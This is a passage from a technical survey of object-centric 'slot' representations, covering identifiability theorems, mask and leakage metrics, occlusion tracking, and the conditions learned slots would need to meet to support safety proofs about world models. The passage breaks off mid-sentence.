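Each slot produces its own image, and the decoder adds the images together. A mug's contribution therefore doesn't depend on what the other slots contain, so what the decoder learned about a high mug from scenes with two high mugs still applies when the other mug is low.

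An additive decoder does not make the encoder generalise. The encoder has only ever received familiar combinations and may misread a new one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore take slots from two training images, shuffle them into a new combination $z'$, render it and encode the result again. They penalise any difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{z'} \big\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z')) - z' \big\rVert^2 .$$

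They prove that slot identifiability extends to every combination if this loss and the reconstruction error are both zero, and the decoder is additive and is compositional on the training data. The true renderer must again be compositional and irreducible, and the set of training scenes must be convex.

The standard Slot Attention decoder is not additive because its slots interact. Its masks must sum to one at every pixel, so a change in one slot alters how much of another slot's image is visible. This lets the decoder draw one object in front of another. Wiedemer and colleagues changed the model one step at a time, using images of two shapes that never overlapped. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect.

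| Version of Slot Attention | Identifiability, familiar combinations | Identifiability, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also with consistency loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The standard model did much worse on new combinations, which could not have been predicted from its nearly perfect score on familiar ones. The additive decoder hardly helped until the consistency loss corrected the encoder. Even a score of 0.94 is modest for a safety proof, because it would mean a typical error of about 7 cm for a position distributed uniformly along a one-metre table.

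*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) reaches similar conclusions about additive decoders under different conditions, but leaves to future work the masked decoders that most slot models use. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) examine whether a decoder is needed at all. They find that the restrictions needed to generalise to new combinations are simple for a decoder and can be enforced directly, in contrast to those for an encoder. In their experiments, methods without a decoder often failed on new combinations unless they had large-scale pretraining. This counts against world models such as C-SWM, which have no decoder to restrict.

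All of this concerns the representation of a scene. A model that can encode two mugs in a new arrangement may still fail to predict what happens to them next. If the mugs never touched in training, neither an additive decoder nor a consistency loss will enable the model to predict the result of a collision between them.

### Letting objects interact in the image

A shiny bowl reflects the mug beside it, so some of its pixels depend on both. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extend the theory to such cases. Their principle is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. They define the complexity of an interaction through derivatives of the renderer:

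- Two latent numbers have no interaction if no pixel responds to both.
- They have at most first-order interaction if $\partial^2 f/\partial z_i \partial z_j = 0$. A pixel equal to $a + b$ meets this condition.
- They have at most second-order interaction if all the third derivatives that involve both are zero. A pixel equal to $ab$ qualifies, such as a reflection whose brightness is the mug's brightness times the bowl's shininess.

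Suppose that objects have at most $n$th-order interaction with each other, and that no object can be split into two parts whose interaction is also at most $n$th-order. An invertible model then recovers the objects if its slots have at most $n$th-order interaction too. Brady and colleagues prove this for $n = 0$, 1 and 2, under further technical conditions on the renderer and on the set of observed scenes, and conjecture it for larger $n$. The theorem from 2023 is the case $n = 0$, and the additive-decoder result falls under $n = 1$.

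Enforcing these limits exactly is practical only in low dimensions. For images, they trained a transformer with two penalties. One discourages the decoder from attending to several slots when it draws a pixel, and the other discourages the model from using more latent capacity than it needs. They tested it on Sprites, which has simple 2D shapes that rarely overlap, and on CLEVR6, which has rendered 3D scenes with shadows and reflections. J-ARI measures whether pixels from the same object depend mainly on the same slot. JIS measures how close each pixel comes to depending on only one slot, and reaches 100 when every pixel does.

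| Model | Sprites, J-ARI | Sprites, JIS | CLEVR6, J-ARI | CLEVR6, JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, slots decoded separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer decoder | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

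On CLEVR6, the transformer without penalties scored 92.7 for grouping pixels but only 54.8 for exclusivity (JIS). A model can therefore segment scenes well despite a great deal of sharing between slots. The capacity penalty accounted for most of the improvement, which fits the earlier finding about oversized slots. The model with the highest JIS on CLEVR6, 95.3, scored that high partly because it failed to draw reflections, which made its picture of the scene less accurate. JIS also measures only how the decoder uses the slots, so information that the decoder ignores would not lower it.

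### Moving objects and shadows

Brady and colleagues acknowledge that reflections, translucent objects, and pixels at the border where one object hides another break compositionality. Moving objects are a more serious problem. Brady and colleagues say that the pixels belonging to an object can change from scene to scene, but their theorem assumes that every combination of slot values is possible and that derivatives are continuous. Together, these assumptions tie each pixel to the same object in every scene.

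Suppose a pixel responds to mug A in some scene, and mug B moves while A stays still. While the pixel responds to A, it cannot respond to B, so neither its value nor its sensitivity to A changes as B moves. Since that sensitivity can't reach zero without changing, the pixel responds to A wherever B goes. If the pixel responded to B in some other scene, then by the same argument it would respond to B wherever A went. Combining that position of B with the present position of A would therefore give a scene in which the pixel responded to both. This would violate compositionality, so the two mugs can never appear at the same pixel, even in different scenes.

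The theorem by Wiedemer and colleagues requires a convex set of scenes, so restricting the data to scenes without overlap is not enough to make it apply. If two mugs can swap places, convexity requires the set to include the average of the two arrangements, which puts both mugs in the same spot.

*Interaction Asymmetry* is more flexible, because the observed scenes need not include every combination and an additive renderer lets several objects use the same pixel. Its treatment of interactions is still restrictive. Brady and colleagues prove that a renderer with at most $n$th-order interaction has the form

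$$f(z) = \sum_{k} f^k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha,$$

where the second sum is a polynomial of degree at most $n$. All the interaction between objects is in the polynomial. But a polynomial interaction that vanishes throughout some region of scenes vanishes everywhere. If a mug darkens the bowl only when it stands close by, no finite $n$ describes this exactly. Hard edges in occlusion cause the same difficulty.

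Trained models can still separate objects in scenes like these, and often do on simple images. But the theorems do not explain this success, and a verifier cannot rely on them as a guarantee.

### How wrong a nearly perfect model can be

The theorem from 2023 requires a loss of exactly zero, which no trained network reaches. One might hope that a tiny loss guarantees a nearly correct separation, but the six-pixel camera shows that it doesn't. Make the third and sixth pixels very faint:

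$$x_3 = 0.01(a_1 + a_2), \qquad x_6 = 0.01(b_1 + b_2).$$

The renderer is still compositional and irreducible. Suppose a model's first slot holds $a_1$ and $b_1$ and its second holds $a_2$ and $b_2$. The model reconstructs every image perfectly, and only the two faint pixels depend on both slots. Each adds $0.01 \times 0.01$ to the contrast, for a total of 0.0002, so the loss is almost zero even though each slot contains half of each mug. Any useful bound would therefore have to depend on how strongly the parts of an object share information, as well as on the loss, and irreducibility sets no minimum strength for that sharing.

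Buchholz and Schölkopf study the same kind of fragility more generally. Some identifiability theorems restrict the renderer to a class of functions, such as piecewise linear ones, that can approximate any continuous renderer arbitrarily closely. Wrong answers can then fit almost as well as the correct one, even though the theorem rules them out. In one experiment, they initialized a network at the true solution of such a problem, and training moved it to a different solution.

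They also prove that if the renderer nearly preserves small distances and the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, a model that assumes exact preservation still approximately recovers those variables. But this result applies when each variable is a single number independent of the others, whereas slots are groups of numbers that may depend on one another.

Two papers from 2026 provide more general error bounds. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, consider latent variables that would make separate parts of an observation independent if the usual assumptions held. In their example, a patient's breathing affects several regions of a chest X-ray, so the regions stay correlated even when the disease is known. They bound the error $\varepsilon$ in the recovered latent state by

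$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\kappa P + \hat\kappa \hat P}{c}.$$

Here $P$ and $\hat P$ bound how badly the assumption fails for the true and the learned representation, $\kappa$ and $\hat\kappa$ measure how much this failure is amplified, and $c$ measures how clearly different latent states produce different data. However, $\varepsilon$ is the distance to *some* invertible transformation of the whole latent state. The mixture of $a + b$ and $a - b$ is such a transformation, so it could have $\varepsilon = 0$. Li and colleagues leave approximate recovery of the separate components to future work.

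*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) bounds how much representations can differ beyond a rigid transformation. The bound depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. A 45-degree rotation is rigid, so this bound also allows the representations of two mugs to be thoroughly mixed. None of these results bounds how much information about one object can leak into another's slot.

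### Names, units and dynamics

Even perfect slot identifiability leaves open some questions that matter for a safety property, including which slot holds which object. The theorem from 2023 gives each object a permanent slot, but only because it assumes that every image has a single correct setting of the slots. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, point out that this assumption fails for an unordered set of objects, since swapping two identical blue balls leaves the image unchanged.

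They illustrate the consequence with four identical balls in a square. Rotating the square by 90 degrees moves every ball to its neighbour's place and leaves the image unchanged, so an encoder must give the same output. But if each slot followed its own ball smoothly, the slots would end up in a different order. The encoder's output must therefore jump at some point during the rotation. A property about "object 1" could change its meaning at that point, although nothing abrupt happened in the scene. Video models that start from the previous frame's slots can avoid the jump, but these theorems do not cover slots that also depend on the past.

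Learning also leaves the units undetermined, because $h_k$ can be any diffeomorphism. Suppose a slot stores a position $p$, measured in units of 10 cm, as $p^3 + p$. The stored values of two points 10 cm apart differ by 2 at the centre of the table and by 332 a metre away. Checking a condition such as "the mugs stay 10 cm apart" therefore requires a calibration from slots to physical distances.

Extra data can narrow this freedom. Mansouri and colleagues use pairs of images in which one property of one object has changed, and recover the properties up to their order, scale and offset. Because all objects share one encoder, a change to one object also helps recover the properties of the others. Recovering the positions of ten mugs, with two coordinates each, therefore takes two independent kinds of change instead of twenty.

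*LINSLOT* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) identifies the properties inside a slot without such pairs, up to their order and a shift. It assumes that a slot is a sum of contributions from its properties and that each property's values form clusters. It also assumes that no property's number of clusters is the product of other properties' numbers. Six shapes, three colours and two sizes would break this condition, because the six shapes could equally be the six combinations of colour and size. The theorem assumes the slots are already correct, so it adds to the earlier results but cannot replace them.

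These theorems cover only static images, although Brady and colleagues suggest motion as a useful source of extra information. Exact slot identifiability still helps with dynamics. Each $h_k$ changes the description of only one object, so the true dynamics have the same coupling graph in learned slots as in true ones. If the bowl does not affect the real mug, a correct transition function for the mug's slot does not need the bowl's slot as an input. The theorems do not guarantee that training will find this function.

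## How cleanly trained slots separate objects, and on which scenes

Few trained models or realistic scenes meet the conditions of the identifiability theorems, so researchers still have to measure how well slots separate objects. They mostly compare the slots' masks with the true outlines of the objects, using FG-ARI and mBO, the same scores used earlier to compare slots with segmenters. Both scores can be high for slots that a verifier could not use, because a mask doesn't show what else the slot's vector contains.

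### Two scores for masks

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, ignores the background and counts pairs of object pixels. Of the $N$ pairs, let $T$ be the number that belong to the same true object, $P$ the number that fall in the same mask, and $B$ the number that do both. If the masks kept their sizes but their pixels were random, $B$ would be $TP/N$ on average. The score corrects for this:

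$$\text{FG-ARI} = \frac{B - TP/N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(T+P) - TP/N}.$$

Perfect masks score 1 and random ones about 0. The other score, mean best overlap, finds the mask that fits each true object best and averages the overlaps:

$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_j \frac{|G_k \cap M_j|}{|G_k \cup M_j|}.$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of pixels of true object $k$, and $M_j$ is the set of pixels in mask $j$. Papers usually report both scores multiplied by 100.

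Suppose a 400-pixel image shows a robot arm that covers 100 pixels, two mugs that cover 10 each, and 280 pixels of background.

| Masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| One exact mask for each object | 100 | 100 |
| One mask covers both mugs | 97 | 67 |
| Two masks cover half of the arm each | 37 | 83 |
| One mask for each object, but the arm's mask includes 100 background pixels and each mug's mask includes 90 | 100 | 23 |

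Merging the two mugs is a serious error for a verifier, because no slot then describes either mug alone. But it hardly lowers FG-ARI, because the arm contains 4,950 pairs of pixels and each mug only 45. Splitting the arm lowers FG-ARI far more. With mBO, merging the mugs lowers the score more than splitting the arm does, because every object has equal weight. But mBO also falls sharply when masks merely include some background.

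*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) leaves FG-ARI out of its results because the metric favours masks that group several objects together. The paper illustrates how misleading FG-ARI can be with its own method, which raised the score on one dataset from 32.24 to 64.11.

For video, researchers compute both scores over all the frames of a clip at once, so a slot that switches objects halfway through lowers them, but only slightly if the object is small.

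### Leakage between slot vectors

Neither score can detect leakage, because the decoder may not use everything a slot contains. Researchers look for leaked information with a probe, a separate network trained to predict an object's true properties from a slot's vector. Brady and colleagues used probes to find the leakage mentioned in the previous section, and their method shows that such measurements need considerable care.

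They first match slots to objects and train a probe on each matched pair, which gives a score $S_1$ for how well slots predict their own objects. They then train a second probe on the next-best matching. Its score, $S_2$, measures how much slots contain about other objects. But a flexible matching procedure can find some apparent relation even when there is no leakage. They therefore repeat the second step with the true object descriptions in place of the slots, which gives a baseline $S_2^{\text{gt}}$, and compute

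$$S = \hat S_1 - \max(\hat S_2, 0), \qquad \hat S_i = \frac{S_i - S_2^{\text{gt}}}{1 - S_2^{\text{gt}}}.$$

For example, if $S_1 = 0.95$, $S_2 = 0.30$ and the baseline is 0.10, then $\hat S_1 = 0.94$, $\hat S_2 = 0.22$ and the final score is 0.72. In all three architectures that Brady and colleagues tested, $\hat S_2$ stayed above zero even as $\hat S_1$ rose. A slot can therefore get better at describing its own object while still storing information about another.

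The shapes in that experiment had independent properties. In a kitchen, a cup's position is correlated with its saucer's, so even a perfect slot for the cup would partly predict the saucer's position. Brady and colleagues had this problem with correlated synthetic data and left out the second score there. A probe also gives only a lower limit on leakage. If it predicts the bowl's position from the mug's slot, the slot contains that information, but if it fails, another network, possibly the transition model, might still succeed.

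*Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) proposed earlier probe-based scores. It fits a linear regression from all the slots to each object's coordinates and uses the size of the weights to indicate which slots matter for which objects. One score is high when few slots contribute to each object, and another is high when each slot encodes few objects. These scores separate two faults that FG-ARI combines, but they could miss duplicated information. If the bowl's slot encodes the bowl's position precisely and the mug's slot encodes it less precisely, the regression can use the precise copy and give the other almost no weight.

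*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) instead uses a language model to test whether slots contain enough information to answer questions about an image. With slots from the SlotDiffusion model, the language model correctly answered 73.5% of questions about whether an object was present but only 41.3% of questions about relations between objects. These results are useful evidence of what slots leave out, but weaker evidence of how well they separate objects, since we can't tell from a correct answer which slot supplied the information.

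### Objects split across slots

If a scene has more objects than the model's fixed number of slots, some objects have to share a slot. If it has fewer, the spare slots often take parts of the same object. Wen and colleagues point out that more slots allow a finer division of the scene but make prediction require more computation.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues try to repair the second fault by merging slots that attend to the same patches. For two slots whose shares of patch $n$ are $a_n$ and $b_n$, they measure

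$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_n a_n b_n}{\sum_n a_n + \sum_n b_n - \sum_n a_n b_n}.$$

The method merges the pair of slots with the largest overlap, recomputes the overlaps and repeats until none exceeds a threshold estimated from the training data. The merged vector is an average of the two slots' vectors, weighted by how much attention each slot had.

The method finds slots that compete for the same patches, but it misses an object that is divided cleanly between two slots. If two slots each take half of the attention on all ten patches of a mug, their overlap is $2.5/7.5$, or one third, the largest value that two competing slots can reach. If one slot instead takes all of the attention on the left five patches and the other takes all of it on the right five, the overlap is zero and the method keeps the slots separate.

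The method still improved masks on both photographs and rendered scenes. Adding it to the DINOSAUR model during training raised mBO from 44.0 to 47.8 on the photographs of PASCAL VOC and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with scanned objects. On PASCAL VOC, a version of mBO that groups objects by class stayed at the original model's 51.2 when the redundant slots were switched off, but rose to 55.3 when they were merged. The redundant slots evidently contained information about the object that the remaining slot lacked.

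Chatzisavvas and colleagues also show that a slot can't be treated as a whole object when the object is split across several slots. When they deleted an object's slot in SlotDiffusion and regenerated the image, parts of the object remained because other slots also described it. When they merged the slots before deleting them, the object disappeared completely in the examples they show.

A verifier that changes or constrains one slot would have the same problem. Splitting an object across slots also adds states. If two slots each record the full state of a mug with ten possible states, they have 100 combinations, of which only ten can occur. Merging the slots removes this redundancy, but the number of slots then varies from scene to scene, and a set of transition tables needs a fixed list of components.

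### Hidden objects and swapped identities

A slot can also lose its object when something hides the object, because Slot Attention updates each slot with a weighted mean over patches. Suppose a mug goes behind a box, and its slot keeps only 1% of the attention on each of five nearby patches. Dividing by the total gives each patch a weight of one fifth, the same as if the slot had all of the attention on them. The slot therefore receives a full-strength update from patches that show something else, and the box gradually replaces the mug in its vector.

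Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, measured how often an object returns to the same slot after being hidden. They used LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it away. Their baseline was SlotContrast, a video model trained to keep each slot similar to itself from one frame to the next. With a static camera, the target returned to its original SlotContrast slot after only 32% of occlusions.

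Their own model, iSEE, raised this to 86%. It divides the attention a slot receives now by the highest level it received earlier in the clip. If a slot's strongest attention shares averaged 0.9 at their peak and now average 0.09, the ratio is 0.1, which suggests the object is hidden. The model then stops updating the slot's description of the object's appearance until the ratio recovers. It stores position separately, in four of the slot's 64 numbers, and another component keeps estimating the hidden object's position. That component learns from where objects reappear, so training needs no labels.

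The results below are for the static camera. RAM is a tracker trained with labelled boxes, identities and visibility.

| Length of occlusion | SlotContrast | iSEE | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1.0 seconds | 63.4% | 95.1% | 90.2% |
| 1.0 to 2.1 seconds | 27.3% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| 2.1 to 4.2 seconds | 20.4% | 91.8% | 85.7% |
| Over 4.2 seconds | 23.9% | 77.5% | 88.7% |

With a moving camera, SlotContrast returned the target to its slot after only about 12 to 14% of occlusions longer than a second. The model had 11 slots, so a random choice would have been right about 9% of the time. For the longest occlusions, iSEE's rate fell to 64.2%. On KITTI, a set of real driving videos with occlusions of up to 2.2 seconds, RAM returned cars to their slots after 87.1% of occlusions, iSEE after 48.4% and SlotContrast after 29.0%.

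The mask scores barely reflected this fault. On the same static-camera dataset, adding only the rule for detecting hidden objects to SlotContrast raised the share of correct returns from 32.2% to 77.6%, but raised video FG-ARI only from 94.2 to 94.5. This is probably because a single object usually covers few of the pixels in a clip, so losing track of it changes few of the pixel pairs that FG-ARI compares. A proof that object 1 stays out of a forbidden area would fail at the first such swap, even if the masks were good on average.

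Mask quality itself also varies greatly with the kind of scene. Each cell gives FG-ARI followed by mBO:

| Dataset | SlotContrast | iSEE |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CATER, static camera | 94.2 / 21.5 | 96.6 / 23.9 |
| LA-CATER, moving camera | 83.1 / 13.7 | 89.4 / 17.8 |
| MOVi-C | 66.9 / 32.0 | 71.6 / 36.0 |
| KITTI | 42.4 / 12.4 | 48.9 / 22.9 |

On LA-CATER, FG-ARI is very high but mBO is low, which resembles the last row of the earlier example, where the masks separated the objects but also included background. On real driving scenes, both scores are low.

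The estimates of hidden positions are good enough for many kinds of tracking but still coarse. Paudel and colleagues count a position as correct if the predicted box's overlap with the true one meets a threshold, and they average the results over thresholds from 10 to 30%. A box that is off by half the object's width overlaps the true one by a third, so it passes every threshold. With the static camera, iSEE scored 80.5 for ordinary occlusions and 78.7 for objects that a cone carried away, while SlotContrast scored 8.6 and 3.5.

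Separating position from appearance also helped the model predict how objects move. On MOVi-C, a predictor that received each object's motion as an action came within 3.9 FG-ARI points of slots computed from the true future frames. The same kind of predictor using SlotContrast's slots fell 9.4 points short.

When an object disappears, its slot can still move to a similar-looking object, which would be a particular risk on a table of identical mugs. The model also inherits a fixed number of slots. A slot can't follow an object after an occlusion unless it was on that object beforehand.

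### Better masks and better plans

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues tested how much mask quality matters for planning. They saved a SlotContrast encoder at different stages of training and trained a world model on the slots from each stage, keeping the dynamics model's architecture and the planner the same. The main task was Push-T, in which the planner must bring the T-shaped block and the agent that pushes it to within 20 pixels of their goals, with the block's angle correct to within 20 degrees.

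Planning success correlated strongly with both scores, at 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. The gains levelled off once the slots were well bound, with each object in its own slot. The correlation does not isolate the effect of clean masks, because other things also improve as an encoder trains, such as how steadily a slot keeps its object.

A comparison between two fully trained encoders supports the same conclusion. The planner succeeded in 84.7% of trials with well-bound slots from SlotContrast, and in 74.7% with slots from VideoSAUR, the encoder that Causal-JEPA uses. VideoSAUR's slots visibly break objects apart and mix them with the background. With 50 goals and three random seeds, the difference is 15 successes out of 150. That is large enough to matter, but planning success is still a weak test of whether slots correspond to objects, because the planner succeeded about three times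 out of four even with badly separated slots.

Nazirjonov and colleagues also re-examined two additions from Causal-JEPA. One is masking, which hides the histories of some slots during training. The other is proprioception, the robot's own readings of its position. The table gives success rates on Push-T:

| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots masked | One masked | Two masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
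| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |

Masking helped only when the slots were poor and the model also had position readings (proprioception). Without proprioception, masking made planning worse with either encoder. Masking was meant to teach the model how objects affect one another. If it did, it should have helped without proprioception too. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model used proprioception as a shortcut instead. Causal-JEPA's good results are therefore weaker evidence that its slots capture interactions.

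In the second task, OGBench-Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to within 4 cm of a goal. Slot quality stopped predicting success early in training because, as in the opening example, the large arm dominates the average scores and the small cube contributes little. The task is also lenient because it ignores where the arm ends up. Random actions succeed 48% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the slot planner.

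An object's latent vector can also shift when objects touch, even if the masks are good and the predictions are accurate. A particle-based world model trained without labels on a simulated cube-lifting task reconstructed and predicted its scenes well, including some with unfamiliar appearances. Policies trained on its latent states still did worse than DreamerV3. The latent vectors shifted when several objects interacted, which appears to be an important cause of unstable learning.

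Such a fault would be hard to detect from an average leakage score. If objects touch in 5% of frames, a score of 0.6 during contact and zero otherwise averages only 0.03. But a safety proof needs the slots to be reliable during contact, when one object can knock over another.

### Rivals without slots on changed scenes

Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their slot planner with two models that have no slots. DINO-WM plans over dense features, while LeWM encodes each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained LeWM's encoder and predictor together from pixels. One part of the loss penalizes errors in predicting the next vector. The other keeps the vectors spread out in a Gaussian distribution, which prevents the encoder from giving every frame the same output.

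LeWM is competitive on familiar scenes. It beat DINO-WM on Push-T, even when DINO-WM also had proprioception, and was slightly behind on OGBench-Cube. It planned up to 48 times faster. Small probe networks could recover the T-shaped block's location from LeWM's vector with a correlation of 0.999, and its angle with 0.990. A model can therefore hold accurate information about the objects in a simple scene without slots. But the predictor works on the vector as a whole, so a verifier has no smaller component to check separately.

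The differences between the models became much clearer when Nazirjonov and colleagues changed one feature of the scene at a time. On Push-T, each model had trained with one set of colours, sizes and shapes. When the objects had new colours, the slot planner kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was hard for all three, especially LeWM. On OGBench-Cube, the slot planner and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change, including new lighting and a camera turned by five degrees. LeWM's success rate dropped almost to that of random actions when the background colour or camera angle changed.

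Nazirjonov and colleagues think the slot planner and DINO-WM are robust mostly because both use frozen features from pretrained vision networks. Slots may add a little robustness, but the experiment does not show that dividing the scene into objects makes a planner robust.

LeWM's collapse also shows that low prediction error in one test can be misleading. Maes and colleagues measured the model's prediction error when something changed during an episode. The error rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place but not when an object changed colour, yet LeWM planned badly with objects of unfamiliar colours.

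Every model failed on Push-T when the objects had new shapes. An L-shaped block turns differently from a T-shaped one under the same push, so a model must make new predictions about contact even if it recognises the block perfectly. Pretrained features can help a model find an unfamiliar object but not predict how the object will move. A verifier would therefore have to state which shapes its guarantee covers.

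Object-centric models have long been sensitive to image conditions. *RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) tested six earlier models on rendered scenes with blur, clouds, noise and other disturbances, scoring the average overlap between predicted and true masks out of 100. SPAIR, the best model on clean images, fell from 73.0 to 30.9 when the brightness curve changed and to 23.6 under lens distortion, but lost less than two points with added noise. The lens distortion result is harder to interpret because distortion moves the objects' pixels, so correct masks may no longer line up with the original outlines.

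Drenkow and Unberath conclude that dividing an image into objects does not by itself make a model robust. Even training on images with the same disturbances did not guarantee robustness. The models they tested lacked the pretrained features that SlotContrast and DINO-WM use, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The conclusion about object structure still fits the newer results, in which the models with pretrained features were robust with or without slots.

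### New combinations of familiar properties

A new shape is a property value that was absent from the model's training data. Advocates of slots make a narrower claim, that a model which represents objects separately should handle new combinations of properties that were in its training data. For example, a model trained on metal mugs and wooden bowls should be able to handle a wooden mug. Among the studies described here, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) test this claim most carefully, in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*

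They rendered scenes in three styles, CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, and controlled which kinds of object appeared. In CLEVRTex, a kind is a combination of shape, size and material, and there are 192 of them. They reserved 20% of the kinds for testing and made three training sets, containing 80%, 40% and 20% of all the kinds. They call these easy, medium and hard, because a model that has seen fewer kinds must generalise more. For Super-CLEVR, they had to reduce the percentages to 10%, 5% and 1% to make the test difficult enough. Each training set had 40,000 images, with about 42 questions per image, such as how many objects of a certain kind there were.

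The dense representation was the output of DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, with 256 patch vectors per image. The object-centric one, DINOSAURv2, used Slot Attention to compress the same features into seven slots. A transformer with two or five layers then answered the questions. Each cell gives the accuracy on unseen combinations, with dense features first and slots second:

| Scenes and transformer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
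|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, two layers | 69.5 / 76.5 | 58.8 / 71.1 | 50.0 / 55.6 |
| CLEVRTex, five layers | 85.4 / 82.5 | 70.3 / 73.3 | 55.4 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR, two layers | 60.9 / 60.6 | 57.0 / 58.6 | 49.7 / 50.9 |
| Super-CLEVR, five layers | 68.1 / 64.6 | 63.0 / 60.8 | 51.7 / 52.1 |
| MOVi-C, two layers | 57.5 / 58.5 | 53.6 / 54.7 | 51.4 / 53.0 |
| MOVi-C, five layers | 60.0 / 59.2 | 56.0 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 54.0 |

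With the smaller transformer, slots did better in eight of the nine comparisons, by as much as 12.3 points. With the larger one, dense features did better on all three easy sets, and the two were nearly equal on the hard sets. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior for harder generalisation, but these results support that mainly when the network using the slots is small.

Dense features caught up with slots only when the data was plentiful and diverse and there was ample computing power. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, they needed 1.5 times as much computation as slots to reach the same accuracy, and three times as much to beat them by 3.5 points. On the easy MOVi-C set, they overtook slots only with the five-layer transformer and all 40,000 images. Diversity mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy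 set as with the full medium set.

Slots also outperformed two other ways of reducing the dense features to seven vectors, so their advantage did not come only from having fewer vectors. Kapl and colleagues compared the methods using the two-layer transformer on the easy CLEVRTex set. Slots scored 76.5%, compared with 68.3% for a learned attention layer and 53.0% for grouping patches with k-means clustering. Slot Attention evidently organises the information in a way that a small network can use more easily.

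This is the best evidence here that slots reduce how many combinations a model has to learn from. But it comes from questions about still images, and the network that answers them receives all the slots at once, so leakage between slots would not necessarily lower its score. The scores are also averages over ordinary questions, and even with the best score, 85.4%, about one answer in seven is wrong.

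Kapl and colleagues included an oracle, a transformer that received the true properties of every visible object instead of image features. Perfect slots would provide the same information. After training on the easy CLEVRTex set, the oracle answered almost every question about new combinations correctly, but after training on the hard set, it struggled to reach 80%. Although its input was perfectly divided into objects and properties, the network had learned rules that failed for unfamiliar combinations. The same could happen to a transition model trained on perfect slots, so a verifier would have to check the learned dynamics on new combinations even if every object had its own clean slot.

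## What a proof would need from learned slots

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a world model used in a safety proof need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the property being proved. To prove that two objects on a table never collide, a verifier needs their positions but not their colours. Even a correct proof about a slot-based abstraction is guaranteed to hold for the real table only if the abstraction meets five conditions.

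### Five conditions and one collision

Suppose a robot slides a mug along a shelf towards a glass. The mug's centre starts at 40 cm and moves 2 cm per step for ten steps, so it should stop at 60 cm. The glass's centre is at 70 cm, and the two touch when their centres are 8 cm apart, so the plan has a margin of 2 cm.

The verifier must first reduce each slot to finitely many values and bound the rounding error. If it uses cells 1 cm wide and replaces each position with the centre of its cell, it can misplace the mug by up to 0.5 cm each time it rounds. Over ten roundings, the error can reach 5 cm, far more than the margin. The proof would fail if the abstraction allowed for this error, because the abstraction would then include a collision, but ignoring the error could let the verifier "prove" that an unsafe plan is safe.

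A proof also needs a bound on leakage. With an object's own state fixed, changing anything else in its slot should change its predicted next state by at most a known amount. Suppose the glass's slot also contains a copy of the mug's position, and the transition network uses that copy to predict collisions. A verifier that changes only the mug's slot will find no effect on the glass and may remove the arrow between them from the coupling graph. If it then reduces the glass's slot to the glass's own position, it discards the only information the model could use to predict the collision.

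The coupling graph must include every real influence, or the verifier must bound the ones it omits. If the graph has no arrow from mug to glass, the glass stays at 70 cm in the abstraction even when the robot pushes the mug too far, so a verifier can prove that the glass never falls off the shelf. The learned network may also miss an influence. If a cloth lies under both objects, the mug can drag the glass along before they touch, and a model trained on bare shelves will probably not predict that. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a plan with no violations in the model can still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event.

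Each slot must also keep representing the same object, and the number of occupied slots must match the number of objects. As the mug approaches the glass, one slot may come to represent both, and the other may switch to a plate at the far end of the shelf. The two slots' positions could then be half a metre apart when the mug and glass collide. If the slots swap objects instead, a limit meant for the mug applies to the glass.

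The last condition is a bound on the encoder's errors on real images. The definition of a world model by Li and colleagues gives an exact way to state it. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the camera image, $f$ the encoder, $g$ a function that reads positions from the slots, and $\varphi(w)$ the true positions. Li and colleagues write the requirement as an equation, $g(f(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$. A verifier could accept a weaker version:

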